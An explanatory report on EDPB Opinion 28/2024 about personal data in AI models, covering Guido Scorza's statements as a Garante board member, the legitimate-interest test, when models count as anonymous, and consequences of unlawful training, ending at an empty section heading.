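# Guido Scorza on EDPB Opinion 28/2024 and personal data in AI models

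## Scorza, the Garante and the questions put to the European board

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. The EDPB is the body in which Europe's national data protection authorities agree on how to apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on the use of personal data. The opinion covers when an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, whether a company may train or run such a model without people's consent, and what follows if the training was unlawful.

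In the same month, Italy's authority, the Garante, announced a 15 million euro fine against OpenAI over ChatGPT. A Rome court annulled the fine in 2026, according to slides from ANCI Marche (2026), a regional association of municipalities. In January 2025 the Garante restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Guido Scorza, a technology lawyer, sat on the Garante's four-member board throughout. In the months before the opinion, he had spoken publicly about training AI on what people put online.

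### Scorza and the board of the Garante

Scorza came to the Garante from legal practice and government. He holds a doctorate in legal informatics from the University of Bologna, where he has taught since 2001, and is a founding partner of the law firm E-Lex. According to his speaker biography for the Privacy Symposium, *Guido Scorza*, he has also been legal adviser to Italy's Minister for Innovation and a member of a policy subgroup of the Council of Europe's committee on AI regulation. He writes for the general press and has published a book on artificial intelligence with Alessandro Longo.

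Parliament elects the Garante's board, according to Progetto Winston Smith's policy brief *Sull'indipendenza del Garante Privacy* (2026). Scorza joined the board in 2020. He resigned in January 2026, while Rome prosecutors were investigating all four members for embezzlement and bribery, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy Guarantor* reported. In his resignation statement, he denied any responsibility for the allegations and said he was leaving so that the authority could regain public trust.

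The board decides as a body, which limits what anyone can attribute to a single member. The DeepSeek order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), opens by listing Scorza among those at the meeting, along with the president Pasquale Stanzione, the vice-president Ginevra Cerrina Feroni and Agostino Ghiglia, but the list doesn't record what he argued. The Garante's decisions since his resignation can't be attributed to him. By July 2026, Garante Privacy (2026) listed three board members, without him.

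### Why training a model falls under the GDPR

Personal data, under Article 4(1) GDPR, means any information about an identified or identifiable living person. The definition is deliberately broad, and it covers a phone number on a personal blog or a forum post from which a reader could work out who wrote it. Information stops being personal only when neither the holder of the data nor anyone else could identify the person by any means they are reasonably likely to use. The GDPR still applies to personal data that anyone can read online.

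The organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller, and it is responsible for that use. A contractor that handles the data on the controller's instructions is a processor, with narrower duties. With training data it can be hard to tell which is which, because a developer may scrape the web itself, hire another firm to do so, or acquire a dataset that someone else has scraped. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) call for determining case by case who is the controller for each step. The website's operator is often a controller too, because it published the data. In May 2024, the Garante's *Web scraping ed intelligenza artificiale generativa* (2024) addressed website operators in that role and suggested ways to keep scrapers out where collection for AI training would not fit the purpose of the publication.

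Every use of personal data also needs at least one of the six legal bases in Article 6 GDPR: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interest. Legitimate interest allows use without consent if the interest is lawful, the use is necessary and people's rights do not outweigh the interest. A developer that scrapes millions of pages has no contact with the people who appear on them, so it has no practical way to ask for their consent. Private companies therefore often rely on legitimate interest, as the EDPB notes.

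Web scraping means using automated tools to extract and store information from public websites such as news outlets, social media, discussion forums and blogs. The text collected to train a language model includes names, addresses and life stories, and the GDPR applies to collecting and storing them even if the developer has no interest in any particular person. Training then uses the text to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

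There is rarely any doubt that training used personal data when the text came from the open web. It is much harder to tell whether the finished model still holds any, since it consists of numbers and usually has no records that one could look up. If it holds none, the GDPR does not apply to the model as such, even though the regulation applied to every step of building it. Much of the argument over the opinion depends on whether the finished model holds personal data.

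### The request from Ireland

In mid-June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train its models on posts and photos from Facebook and Instagram, after complaints by the campaign group noyb and action by several EU and UK authorities. Ireland's authority had to deal with the plan because of the GDPR's one-stop shop rule. Under this rule, a company established in the EU answers for cross-border processing mainly to the authority of the country where it has its main establishment, which for Meta and many other large technology firms is Ireland. *The EDPB's Rorschach Test* (2025), by the digital rights network EDRi, also includes noyb's complaints in the background to the Irish request.

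Ireland could have settled its own position first and waited for others to object. Instead it used Article 64(2) GDPR, under which any national authority may ask the EDPB for an opinion on a matter of general application. It told the EDPB that the national authorities had no harmonised position, and on 4 September 2024 it put four questions, which come in substance to these:

1. Does a model trained on personal data always fall outside the definition of personal data? If so, at what stage does the processing of personal data end? If not, when does the problem arise, and how can a developer show that its model is free of personal data?
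2. When a controller relies on legitimate interest to create, update or develop a model, how should it demonstrate that this legal basis is appropriate, both for data it collected from people directly and for data it got elsewhere?
3. How should it demonstrate the same for the use of the model after training?
4. If someone built a model with unlawfully processed personal data, does that affect the lawfulness of using the model later? Ireland asked this separately for models that still process personal data and for models that do not.

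The EDPB had only 14 weeks to adopt the opinion. The law allows eight weeks from the day the file is complete, and the chair added the six further weeks available for complex matters. The file was complete on 13 September, so the deadline was 20 December. The EDPB adopted the opinion on 17 December after consulting the European AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, according to ANSA's *Opinion published on the use of personal data for AI models* (2025).

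Ireland had asked about the creation, training, updating, fine-tuning and operation of models, which the EDPB grouped into two phases, development and deployment. Development covers everything before the model goes into use, including writing the code, collecting and cleaning the data, and training. Deployment covers the use of the model and anything else that happens after development. The EDPB also distinguished the model from the AI system around it. A customer service chatbot, for example, is a system, because it needs a user interface and other components as well as the model that produces its answers. The opinion covers only models trained on personal data, so it doesn't apply to a model trained only on weather measurements.

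### What weight the opinion carries

The opinion is addressed to the national authorities. The EDPB expects them to take "utmost account" of its considerations when they investigate a model, but leaves the judgement on that model to them. The opinion does not itself bind OpenAI, Meta or any other company. Companies must comply with the GDPR, which also requires them to be able to demonstrate compliance. In practice the distinction probably makes little difference to them, since an authority that follows the opinion will ask for the evidence the EDPB has told it to look for.

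The authorities have less room to ignore the opinion. Under Article 65(1)(c) GDPR, if an authority does not follow an opinion of this kind, another authority concerned or the European Commission can bring the matter to the EDPB, which then takes a binding decision. The authorities keep discretion over the facts, because many of the EDPB's answers call for a case-by-case assessment. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, mentioned that discretion in the title of its report, *EDPB opinion sheds light on lawful AI training, DPA discretion*. EDRi was more critical and warned that ambiguities in the opinion may leave companies room to evade the rules.

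An Article 64(2) opinion is also limited to the questions an authority submits. Velli (2025), in *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models*, contrasts such opinions with guidelines, which the EDPB can issue on its own initiative. Velli describes Opinion 28/2024 as the first EDPB position on AI addressed to all the authorities, although the board's ChatGPT taskforce had released a report in May 2024.

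### What it leaves out

The EDPB named five parts of the GDPR that it did not analyse and warned that they may still matter for AI models. A company could therefore satisfy everything in the opinion and still break one of them. Among the five, Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions about people, such as a refusal of credit. Article 35 requires a written impact assessment before processing that is likely to put people at high risk. Article 6(4) governs whether data collected for one purpose may be used for another, and Article 25(1) requires data protection to be built into a product from the start.

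The fifth omission, sensitive data, probably matters most for models trained on the open web. Article 9 GDPR prohibits processing data on health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other subjects unless a listed exception applies. The EDPB did not work out what this means for training, but it did cite *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023). In that case the EU's Court of Justice ruled that, when sensitive and ordinary data cannot be separated at the time of collection, even one sensitive item brings the whole dataset under the prohibition unless an exception applies. Read literally, that would cover almost any large crawl of the web.

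One exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves. The Court reads it narrowly, requiring that the person intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. A newspaper report about somebody's illness does not meet that test, and neither does a friend's post about them. The programme for a May 2025 panel at the Privacy Symposium, *The GDPR and Generative AI After the EDPB Opinion* (2025), listed the use of sensitive data in training among the critical topics the EDPB had left unresolved.

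The EDPB took up the issue in July 2026, in draft guidelines on web scraping adopted for public consultation. They cite another judgment, *GC and Others*, in which the Court applied the prohibition to a search engine only within the limits of its responsibilities, powers and capabilities. The EDPB considers that this reasoning can be relevant to a developer that collects sensitive data incidentally and in residual amounts, provided the developer has taken measures to prevent their collection and dissemination. It still calls for a case-by-case analysis. This position is much less strict than a literal reading of the 2023 judgment, but authorities applying the opinion in early 2025 did not have it.

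### What Scorza has said

There is no known article, post or talk in which Scorza assesses the opinion. This is a little surprising for a lawyer who writes and speaks so often, and a conference recording may still turn up. The available sources are two press reports from 2024, both published before the opinion, and the decisions he took part in as a member of the Garante's board.

The earlier report, Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Scorza*, covers a talk Scorza gave in a personal capacity at the publisher's 37th international conference in the summer of 2024. He said that data publicly available online is not there for training algorithms, and that people must at least have "an easy and effective way to opt-out", which he expected to be difficult in practice. He also defended the Garante's record on ChatGPT, saying it would continue its investigation of OpenAI although the temporary stop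 had been unpopular with Italian consumers. The authority would try to act as fast as possible on AI, he said, even if that sometimes meant making mistakes. But he also described the rights to do business and to innovate as fundamental rights, and said regulators should avoid putting one right in front of another.

On 29 October 2024, seven weeks before the EDPB adopted the opinion, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *AI's use of personal data highlights legal gap that needs filling* that Scorza considered legitimate interest only the least imperfect legal basis open to AI developers and thought legislators should step in. Bertuzzi identified him as a board member of the Garante, but that does not make his view the authority's.

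The Privacy Symposium of May 2025, an obvious occasion for Scorza to comment, held a panel on the opinion on 12 May at 11:00. The programme entry lists no speakers, and the panel is not among the four sessions listed for him. He was scheduled for a more general session on AI and data protection law at 9:30 that morning, where the opinion may well have come up, but the programme does not record what anyone said.

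In its December 2024 press release on the ChatGPT case, the Garante as a body described the opinion as identifying a common approach to some of the most important questions about personal data in AI services (Garante Privacy, 2024). This was a courteous description from an authority with a seat on the EDPB, and it does not commit any individual member of the Garante to that view. Scorza's own statements show what he wanted from the law in the months when the EDPB was preparing the opinion, but whether he thinks the EDPB provided it is a matter of inference.

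## Whether legitimate interest can justify training

The EDPB accepts that legitimate interest can justify both training a model and running it, if the controller passes a three-step test. The GDPR does not rank its legal bases, so a developer need not try consent first. But it must carry out the test before processing starts and document the result. If the developer fails the test and no other legal basis applies, the training was unlawful, and an authority can even order the developer to erase the model.

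### The three steps, applied to a forum

Suppose a small company wants to build an Italian-language chatbot for home repairs. It plans to scrape a public DIY forum where members have posted under usernames for fifteen years. Most posts are about boilers and damp, but members also mention where they live and discuss divorces and illnesses on an off-topic board.

The company's interest must be lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB says, as an example, that developing a conversational agent to assist users may qualify, and the repair chatbot is close to that. "Improving our AI" would probably be too vague, and collecting posts in case some future product needs them would be speculative. An interest that conflicts with other law, such as copyright, can also fail. Most developers should get past this step. Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues, lawyers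 at Bird & Bird, call it quite straightforward in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* and expect the difficulty to come later.

The processing must also be necessary, meaning that it serves the interest and that no less intrusive method would achieve the purpose just as effectively. If the company could build an equally good chatbot from product manuals and licensed repair guides, it would not need to scrape the forum. It can reply that manuals rarely describe what goes wrong in an old house, but that only justifies using the repair boards. Usernames, profile pages and the off-topic board add nothing to a repair chatbot, so the company has to leave them out. The EDPB tells authorities to look closely at the amount of personal data involved. Jameson and colleagues consider the necessity test hard to meet, though it is easier for the developer of a general-purpose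 chatbot, who can argue that almost any text is useful.

Finally, the rights and interests of the people in the data must not outweigh the company's interest. Authorities look at the kind of data, the number of people affected, whether children are among them and how likely any harm is. Financial and location data weigh heavily even though Article 9 does not list them. A post about a boiler is harmless unless it also gives the street and mentions that the house will be empty in August. Scraping tends to count against a developer because it gathers data on many people indiscriminately. The EDPB adds that people who feel watched may start to censor themselves. Benefits also count, and some forum members may be glad of a repair chatbot.

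### Reasonable expectations

Much of the balance depends on whether people could reasonably expect this use of their data at the time and in the context of its collection. Somebody who answered a question about damp in 2012 was writing for other hobbyists, has no relationship with the chatbot company, and may have forgotten the post. The EDPB treats public availability as only one factor, alongside the source's privacy settings, any link between the person and the developer, and whether people know that their data is online.

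Publishing a privacy policy does not in itself create the expectation, because the EDPB says that meeting the GDPR's transparency requirements is not enough. Forum members also have no reason to read the policy of a company they have never heard of. The EDPB cites the Court of Justice's 2023 judgment against Meta, in which the court doubted that "product improvement" could override users' rights when the processing was so extensive and users could not reasonably expect it. If expectations were the only factor, the repair company would probably lose.

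### Safeguards that can tip the balance

If people's rights and interests seem to outweigh a developer's legitimate interest, the developer can add safeguards, which the EDPB calls mitigating measures. These measures count only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires of it.

| What the GDPR already requires | What can count as an extra safeguard |
|---|---|
| A right to object on grounds relating to the person's situation, which the controller can refuse if it has compelling grounds (Article 21) | An opt-out before processing begins, with no reasons needed |
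| Erasure on the grounds listed in Article 17 | Erasure on request even where none of those grounds applies |
| Information for the people in the data (Articles 13 and 14) | Media campaigns, or details of every dataset and how the developer chose it |
| No more personal data than the purpose needs (Article 5) | Replacing the remaining names and email addresses with fake ones |

The EDPB also suggests leaving a reasonable period, whose length it does not specify, between collecting a dataset and using it, so that people have time to exercise their rights. For scraping, the measures it lists include excluding content that could expose people to abuse, websites on particularly sensitive subjects, and websites that refuse scrapers through robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors. A developer may also limit collection to certain periods.

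The repair company could announce its plan on the forum, wait three months, remove the posts of anyone who asks and replace the remaining names and towns with invented ones. It would then have a respectable case, although another authority might weigh the same facts differently. Leaving out the off-topic board would not count further in its favour, because the necessity test already requires that. Any health details left on the repair boards would still raise a separate problem under Article 9.

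### Scorza's position compared with the test

Scorza's two statements from 2024 predate the opinion, and no later statement by him on this test is known. The opinion is more permissive than the personal view he gave in July. It treats public availability as a factor that can help the developer, while he rejected the idea that public data is there to be used for training. He also presented an easy opt-out as the minimum, but the EDPB lists the unconditional opt-out among examples that it expressly calls non-prescriptive.

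The difference is smaller than it looks, because the right to object applies whenever a controller relies on legitimate interest. But a person who objects has to explain their particular situation to the company, which may still refuse, and most people would not call that an easy opt-out.

Scorza called for legislation in October for a practical reason. Bertuzzi reports that Scorza saw significant dilemmas for regulators in implementing the opt-out and enabling people's other rights. He was concerned more about whether people could use the protections attached to the legal basis than about the legal basis itself.

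### Opting out in practice

People can opt out only if they know that a company is collecting their data. In *AI hot mess*, Pesch, a law professor at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, recounts that users of X mostly learned from a viral post that xAI was training its Grok model on their tweets by default. Meta did email its users in 2024, but Pesch says its objection form was so well hidden that media outlets published step-by-step guides to finding it. Both companies could reach the people concerned through their accounts. The repair company would have no such accounts, and forum posts may also mention neighbours who have never visited the forum.

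The GDPR requires a developer to inform people whose data it got from other sources, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Scrapers have an obvious reason to invoke this exception, but the EDPB says it applies only when its requirements are fully met. The EDPB also suggests that scrapers keep an opt-out list where people can register before collection begins. This helps people who already know about the scraper, but they would have to register with every developer separately and give each one enough information to recognise them on the websites in question.

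The Garante has tried two other approaches. In May 2024 it issued a note to website operators, and its *Provvedimento del 20 maggio 2024* (2024) lists Scorza among those at the meeting that adopted the note. In the ChatGPT case, where it also faulted OpenAI's legal basis for training, the Garante announced in a press release that OpenAI would have to run a six-month campaign to tell users and non-users about the collection of their data and their right to object. Such a campaign can reach people whom no company has on file, but few developers would run one voluntarily.

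Objecting after training is even harder. Pesch points out that Meta's form covers only future use of the data. Deleting a post from the dataset does not undo its effect on a model's weights, and retraining a large model for every objection would be impractical. The EDPB mentions techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress" personal data after training, a channel for people to report that a model has reproduced their data, and filters on the model's output. A filter may stop a chatbot from printing someone's address, but it does not remove the address from the model.

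Scorza's worry seems well founded for scraped data. It is weaker for a platform that trains on its own users' posts, because the platform can notify them and wait before it starts. That delay is probably the most useful safeguard on the EDPB's list, because people who object during it can still keep their data out of the model.

### The warning to GEDI

The Garante dealt with a related problem three weeks before the EDPB adopted the opinion. GEDI, the publisher of *la Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, had agreed to share its editorial content with OpenAI. According to DataGuidance's *Italy*, the Garante received GEDI's impact assessment on 19 November 2024. The assessment showed that the material would contain personal data, including sensitive data and data about criminal convictions.

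GEDI relied on legitimate interest. The Garante found it not clear enough how a basis GEDI used for journalism could also cover passing the same data to OpenAI and training OpenAI's models on it. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim ruling in GPDP investigation into agreements between GEDI Gruppo Editoriale* dates the warning to 27 November and says the Garante also objected to inadequate transparency and ineffective mechanisms for protecting people's rights. According to Tech Monitor, GEDI replied that the project had not started and that it had given OpenAI no editorial content.

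A warning concerns processing that has not yet happened, so the Garante did not find an infringement. DataGuidance lists Articles 9, 10, 13 and 14 as at risk of being infringed. These cover sensitive data, criminal records and the duty to inform. The list does not include Article 6, which contains legitimate interest. The Garante had serious doubts about the legal basis, but it did not rule that legitimate interest can never cover such a deal.

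The doubts are consistent with the test the EDPB published soon afterwards. A person named in a court report did not write the article and may have no dealings with either GEDI or OpenAI. They might expect people to read about the case in the newspaper, but would hardly expect the publisher to hand over the report as training material. The warning does not show what Scorza himself thought of the deal.

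### Whether the opinion leaves too much open

EDRi compared the opinion to a Rorschach test, in which everyone sees what they want to see. It mainly objected that the focus on legitimate interest weakens the requirement for explicit consent and could allow companies to use personal data without permission. It also criticised the short timetable and said that stakeholders had limited and unequal access to the process.

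Companies had the opposite complaint. Jameson and colleagues counted 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might" in the opinion, and expect national authorities to diverge as a result. They had hoped for practical solutions and found the French authority's guidance on legitimate interest more comprehensive, though they suspect the EDPB was deliberately ambiguous. In *EDPB Opinion on AI Data Processing* (2024), however, the trade association CCIA Europe welcomed the confirmation of legitimate interest as a step towards "more legal certainty".

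Both criticisms are about an authority's discretion to demand every safeguard on the list, or to accept a few and let the training go ahead. EDRi's fear is more plausible where the authority in charge is lenient, because under the one-stop shop rule a company deals mainly with one authority. Companies that are supervised by several authorities, or face lawsuits in several countries, have more reason to worry about uncertainty.

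### The Cologne ruling on Meta

A German court considered the question in May 2025. After Meta revived its plan to train on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users, the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop it. The court refused on 23 May.

The court's reasoning followed the three steps closely. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), Meta had an economic interest in developing and marketing a new AI product. heise online's *Urgent decision* reports that the court saw no equally effective but less intrusive means, since training needed large amounts of data that Meta could not reliably anonymise in full. On balance, Meta's interest prevailed, partly because users had known of the plan since 2024 and could object. Another law firm, Freshfields (2025), found the decision convincing and in line with the EDPB's opinion.

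The ruling came in expedited proceedings, where judges review the evidence only briefly, and the parties can still bring a full case. Mondaq's *AI models may be trained with publicly available data from social networks* notes that it does not bind other courts. Pesch also criticises the court for relying on informal statements from a Meta manager and for giving weight to a one-page press release that the Irish authority issued the night before the hearing, which cited no provision of the GDPR. heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the decision "unbelievable" and that the decision extends to sensitive data such as health information.

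The Hamburg data protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, told the court that he considered the processing legally possible for posts published after mid-2024, when Meta had informed its users. That distinction follows from users' reasonable expectations and poses a difficulty for anyone who trains on older posts. According to Pesch, Fuchs planned urgent measures against Meta in Germany but dropped them after the judgment for the sake of a consistent European position. A second application, in Schleswig-Holstein, failed in August 2025 because that court saw no urgency, so it did not settle the issue either.

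The Cologne ruling is the best evidence so far that a company can pass the legitimate interest test with a large dataset and an ordinary opt-out. But Meta could notify the people whose posts it used, and even Pesch concedes that Meta's announcement and objection form gave users more control than its rivals offered. The ruling gives much weaker support to a company that scrapes other people's websites.

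### The Digital Omnibus

Legislators may write the legal basis into the GDPR itself. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Its amendments to the EU's AI Act have been in force since July 2026, but those to the GDPR are still under negotiation. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026).

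The Council's text contains a new Article 88bis, which the Commission had numbered 88c. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that the article would expressly allow companies to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest under Article 6. Safeguards and the right to object would apply to all processing for AI, whatever its legal basis. Training data could contain sensitive data only incidentally and residually. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's output and away from third parties.

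Cornelißen says the balancing test would survive because it is part of the Article 6 provision to which the new article refers. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues instead that the text would automatically assume an overriding interest for any use of AI, and that the safeguards the text mentions already apply. The reference to Article 6 supports Cornelißen's reading, though companies would surely argue that legislators had already settled much of the balance in their favour. noyb is largely correct about the right to object, since any controller that relies on legitimate interest must already respect it.

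The Council's text would therefore do little about the gap Scorza described in 2024. It would confirm the legal basis he considered least imperfect, but the provisions that Cornelißen and noyb describe include no new way for people to learn that their data has been scraped or to withdraw it from a finished model.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, responded to the Commission's proposal in a joint opinion on 11 February 2026. Their main objection was to a narrower definition of personal data, as reported by both Madau (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale e protezione dei dati personali nella p.a*, and White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Under the Commission's text, information would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the person it relates to. This matters for training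 because data outside the definition need no legal basis. The Council kept the existing definition but added a rule with a partly similar effect for pseudonymised data, in which codes or other substitutes replace identifying details.

The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can begin only then (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. In October 2026 the political camps were still far apart (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). On 19 November a broad coalition of organisations urged legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification (LDH, 2026, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*). Until a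 new law takes effect, developers still have to pass the three-step test under the current GDPR.

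## When a model is anonymous and what follows from unlawful training

The consequences of unlawful training depend largely on whether the model still contains personal data. If it does, anyone who runs it needs a legal basis.

### How numbers can hold personal data

A language model learns by predicting the next word of its training text. After each round of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights slightly so that the right words become more likely. Most of these adjustments capture general patterns, such as which words tend to appear near "boiler". But if a passage occurs very often, or is very distinctive, the model may reproduce it, so that someone who types the first half gets the second half back word for word.

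The EDPB describes such information as "absorbed" in the model's parameters (its weights). Under the GDPR, personal data need not be stored as a record that anyone could look up. Encoded information can still relate to a person if software can extract it, just as a compressed file is only numbers until somebody opens it. The comparison is imperfect, because a model keeps only fragments of its training text and may garble them. Garbled fragments can still fall under the law, since the EDPB also counts inaccurate personal data that a model has inferred statistically.

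Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They gave models passages of 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from published books and calculated how likely each model was to continue with exactly the next 50. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the likelihood was above one half for passages covering 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, but only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel. This is probably because the web contains many copies of Harry Potter and quotations from it.

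A forum post that appeared once is probably closer to *Sandman Slim*. But a low average gives a developer only limited reassurance, because some people's names and phone numbers are repeated on hundreds of pages, and the average can't be used to judge those cases.

### The two likelihoods

Some models fail the anonymity test from the start because they are designed to provide personal data from their training. The EDPB's examples are a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to imitate their voice and a model built to answer questions about specific people using data from its training set.

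For all other models, an authority has to consider two likelihoods. One is that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, with little or no use of its query interface. The other is that somebody could obtain such data by querying the model, intentionally or not. Both must be insignificant "for any data subject", which means for every person in the training data, so a low average risk is not enough.

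The EDPB sets no percentage for "insignificant". It takes the word from the Court of Justice, which held in *Breyer* (2016) that the risk of identification is insignificant if the law prohibits identifying the person or if doing so would take a disproportionate effort in time, cost and labour. The authority has to consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. These depend on the training data, the model, who can access it, what other information they have, and the available technology. Because technology improves, a model that counts as anonymous today may no longer do so in a few years.

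Who can access a model makes a large difference to whether it counts as anonymous. An authority may demand more testing of a published model than of one that only employees can use, because an unknown number of people with unknown methods can attack it. But a developer should not assume that access will stay restricted, because the assessment also covers unintended disclosure, which presumably includes theft.

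Output filters help meet only half of the test, because a person who has the weights can run the model without the filters. The EDPB expects the assessment to consider direct access to the model.

### What the developer has to show

The developer has to prove its claim. An authority that cannot confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures may find a breach of the GDPR's accountability rule, even if nobody has extracted anything. The EDPB lists the kinds of evidence to look at, none of them decisive alone:

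- The choice of sources, including the criteria for selecting them and whether the developer left out inappropriate ones.
- The preparation of the data. The authority should ask whether the developer considered anonymous or pseudonymised data, why it decided against them if it did, and how it filtered out personal data it did not need.
- The training method. Regularisation discourages a model from learning individual examples by heart. Differential privacy adds calculated noise, so that any one person's data hardly changes the finished model.
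- Measures that limit what the model reveals in its answers.
- Audits and code reviews showing that the developer built the model as planned.
- Tests against known attacks, with details of who ran them, when, how and with what results.

Besides getting a model to recite its training text, known attacks include membership inference and model inversion. Membership inference tries to establish whether a person's data was in the training set. If a model was trained only on data from an addiction clinic's patients, confirming that someone's data was included would reveal that they were a patient there. Model inversion uses a model's output to infer features of the training data. Passing tests for these attacks is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested, so a developer cannot treat one round of testing as final.

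Ideally, the file also contains the web addresses of the sources, the advice of the company's data protection officer and the ratio of training data to parameters. The ratio matters because a model with many parameters and little training text can memorise more of that text. Much of this record is difficult to reconstruct afterwards, so a company will struggle to produce it if it considered anonymity only after scraping the data or bought its dataset from somebody who kept no notes.

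### "Cannot, in all cases"

The EDPB concludes that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous", by which it means they are not always anonymous, rather than never. Ireland had asked whether a finished model falls outside the definition of personal data "in all cases", and the EDPB answered no. Its next sentence calls for a case-by-case assessment, which would be pointless if no model could be anonymous.

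The Italian text is easier to misread. The EDPB's *Parere 28/2024 su taluni aspetti relativi alla protezione dei dati* (2024) concludes that the models "non possano, in ogni caso, essere considerati anonimi". *In ogni caso* can mean "in every case" or "in any case", and the second meaning would rule out anonymity altogether. The context excludes this reading in Italian too. A few paragraphs earlier, the same phrase appears in the question of whether a model must be considered anonymous in every case, and the sentence after the conclusion calls for an assessment *caso per caso*. Someone who reads only the Italian summary could still easily get the rule wrong.

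### Data that are personal for one holder and not for another

On 4 September 2025, nine months after the opinion, the Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* on a question that bears on the test. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names, and kept the means of linking the codes to people.

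The Court held that pseudonymised data are not automatically personal data for everyone who holds them. Whether they are personal data for a recipient such as Deloitte depends on whether that recipient could reasonably identify the people. But the board had a duty to tell people who would receive their data, and the Court assessed that duty from the position of the board, which could identify them, at the time of collection.

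*EDPS v SRB* could help some companies that deploy other people's models. Suppose a hospital trains a model on coded patient records and keeps the key. An outside company that runs the model might get it to reproduce a record but be unable to tell whose it is. The company can then argue that the model contains personal data for the hospital but not for itself. The argument fails if the record contains enough detail to identify the patient without the key.

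The judgment changes little for a model trained on the open web. Scraped text often contains names and addresses in plain view, so whoever extracts them needs no additional information to identify people. A developer that publishes its weights also cannot rely on its own inability to identify people, because the Court has held that data can become personal again once they reach somebody who can. The opinion already directed authorities to consider the different kinds of people who might obtain a model. The judgment makes it matter more who holds the model, but both likelihoods must still be insignificant.

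### What an authority can order

If an authority finds that the training was unlawful, it can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If partial erasure is not possible, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. It can order erasure without a request from anyone whose data is in the dataset.

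Deleting a model is the most drastic of these measures, and the EDPB requires it to be proportionate. The authority may weigh the risks to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of personal data, what is technically and financially feasible, and whether retraining would solve the problem. The US Federal Trade Commission imposed a similar measure in 2022, when it required a company to delete illegally collected children's data and the algorithms built from it.

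The effect of unlawful training on a model's later use depends on who uses the model and whether it still contains personal data. The EDPB considers three scenarios, all of which the repair chatbot can illustrate. Suppose the company never carried out the three-step test, scraped the whole forum, including the off-topic board, and trained its model on everything. When someone asks about a leaking boiler, the output sometimes includes a member's name, their street and the news that the house will be empty in August.

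### The developer keeps using the model

In the first scenario, the repair company puts the chatbot online itself. The model contains personal data, so running it counts as processing and needs a legal basis. The unlawful training does not automatically make this use unlawful. The authority has to examine whether training and deployment served separate purposes, and how far the missing legal basis for training affects the lawfulness of deployment.

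If the company also relies on legitimate interest for the deployment, the unlawful training counts against it in the balancing test. The EDPB mentions the risks to the people concerned and that they may not expect the later use. The forum members did not expect even the training, and the chatbot can now reveal to strangers when their houses are empty, so the company would very probably fail the balancing test.

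An order about the training can also decide the matter without a new balancing test. If the authority orders the company to delete the unlawfully processed data, the company may no longer use them in the chatbot. It could ask for permission to retrain on the repair boards alone, after removing names and addresses. Retraining a small model is affordable, and if the company could show a valid legal basis for it, an authority would have little reason to insist on a harsher measure.

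### Another company deploys the model

In the second scenario, the repair company sells the model to a chain of hardware shops, which offers it to customers. The authority then has to assess the two companies separately. The chain did not scrape the forum, but it is responsible for its own processing and must be able to show that this processing is lawful.

The chain should therefore have checked that the developer had not trained the model on unlawfully processed data before deploying it. It would have needed to ask where the text came from, whether any of it came from a data breach, and whether an authority or court had found an infringement. If the Garante had already published a decision against the repair company, the chain could hardly claim not to have known about the infringement. The EDPB expects a more thorough check where the deployment is riskier for the people in the training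 data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to declare that they comply with data protection law, but this declaration does not conclusively show that they comply with the GDPR.

If the chain relies on legitimate interest, its balancing test must also consider the unlawful training and how severe the original breach was. Filters or access limits can count in its favour if the developer built them in and the chain cannot bypass them.

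The opinion does not explicitly state what happens to a chain that checked carefully and was deceived. Its diligence should help it, particularly when the authority decides on a fine, but a model that gives out addresses remains a problem even if the chain acquired it honestly. The authority can act against both the developer and the deployer. If the developer has to erase data, it may also have to notify the recipients. Notification works when there is one known buyer, but much less well for models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's.

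### The developer makes the model anonymous first

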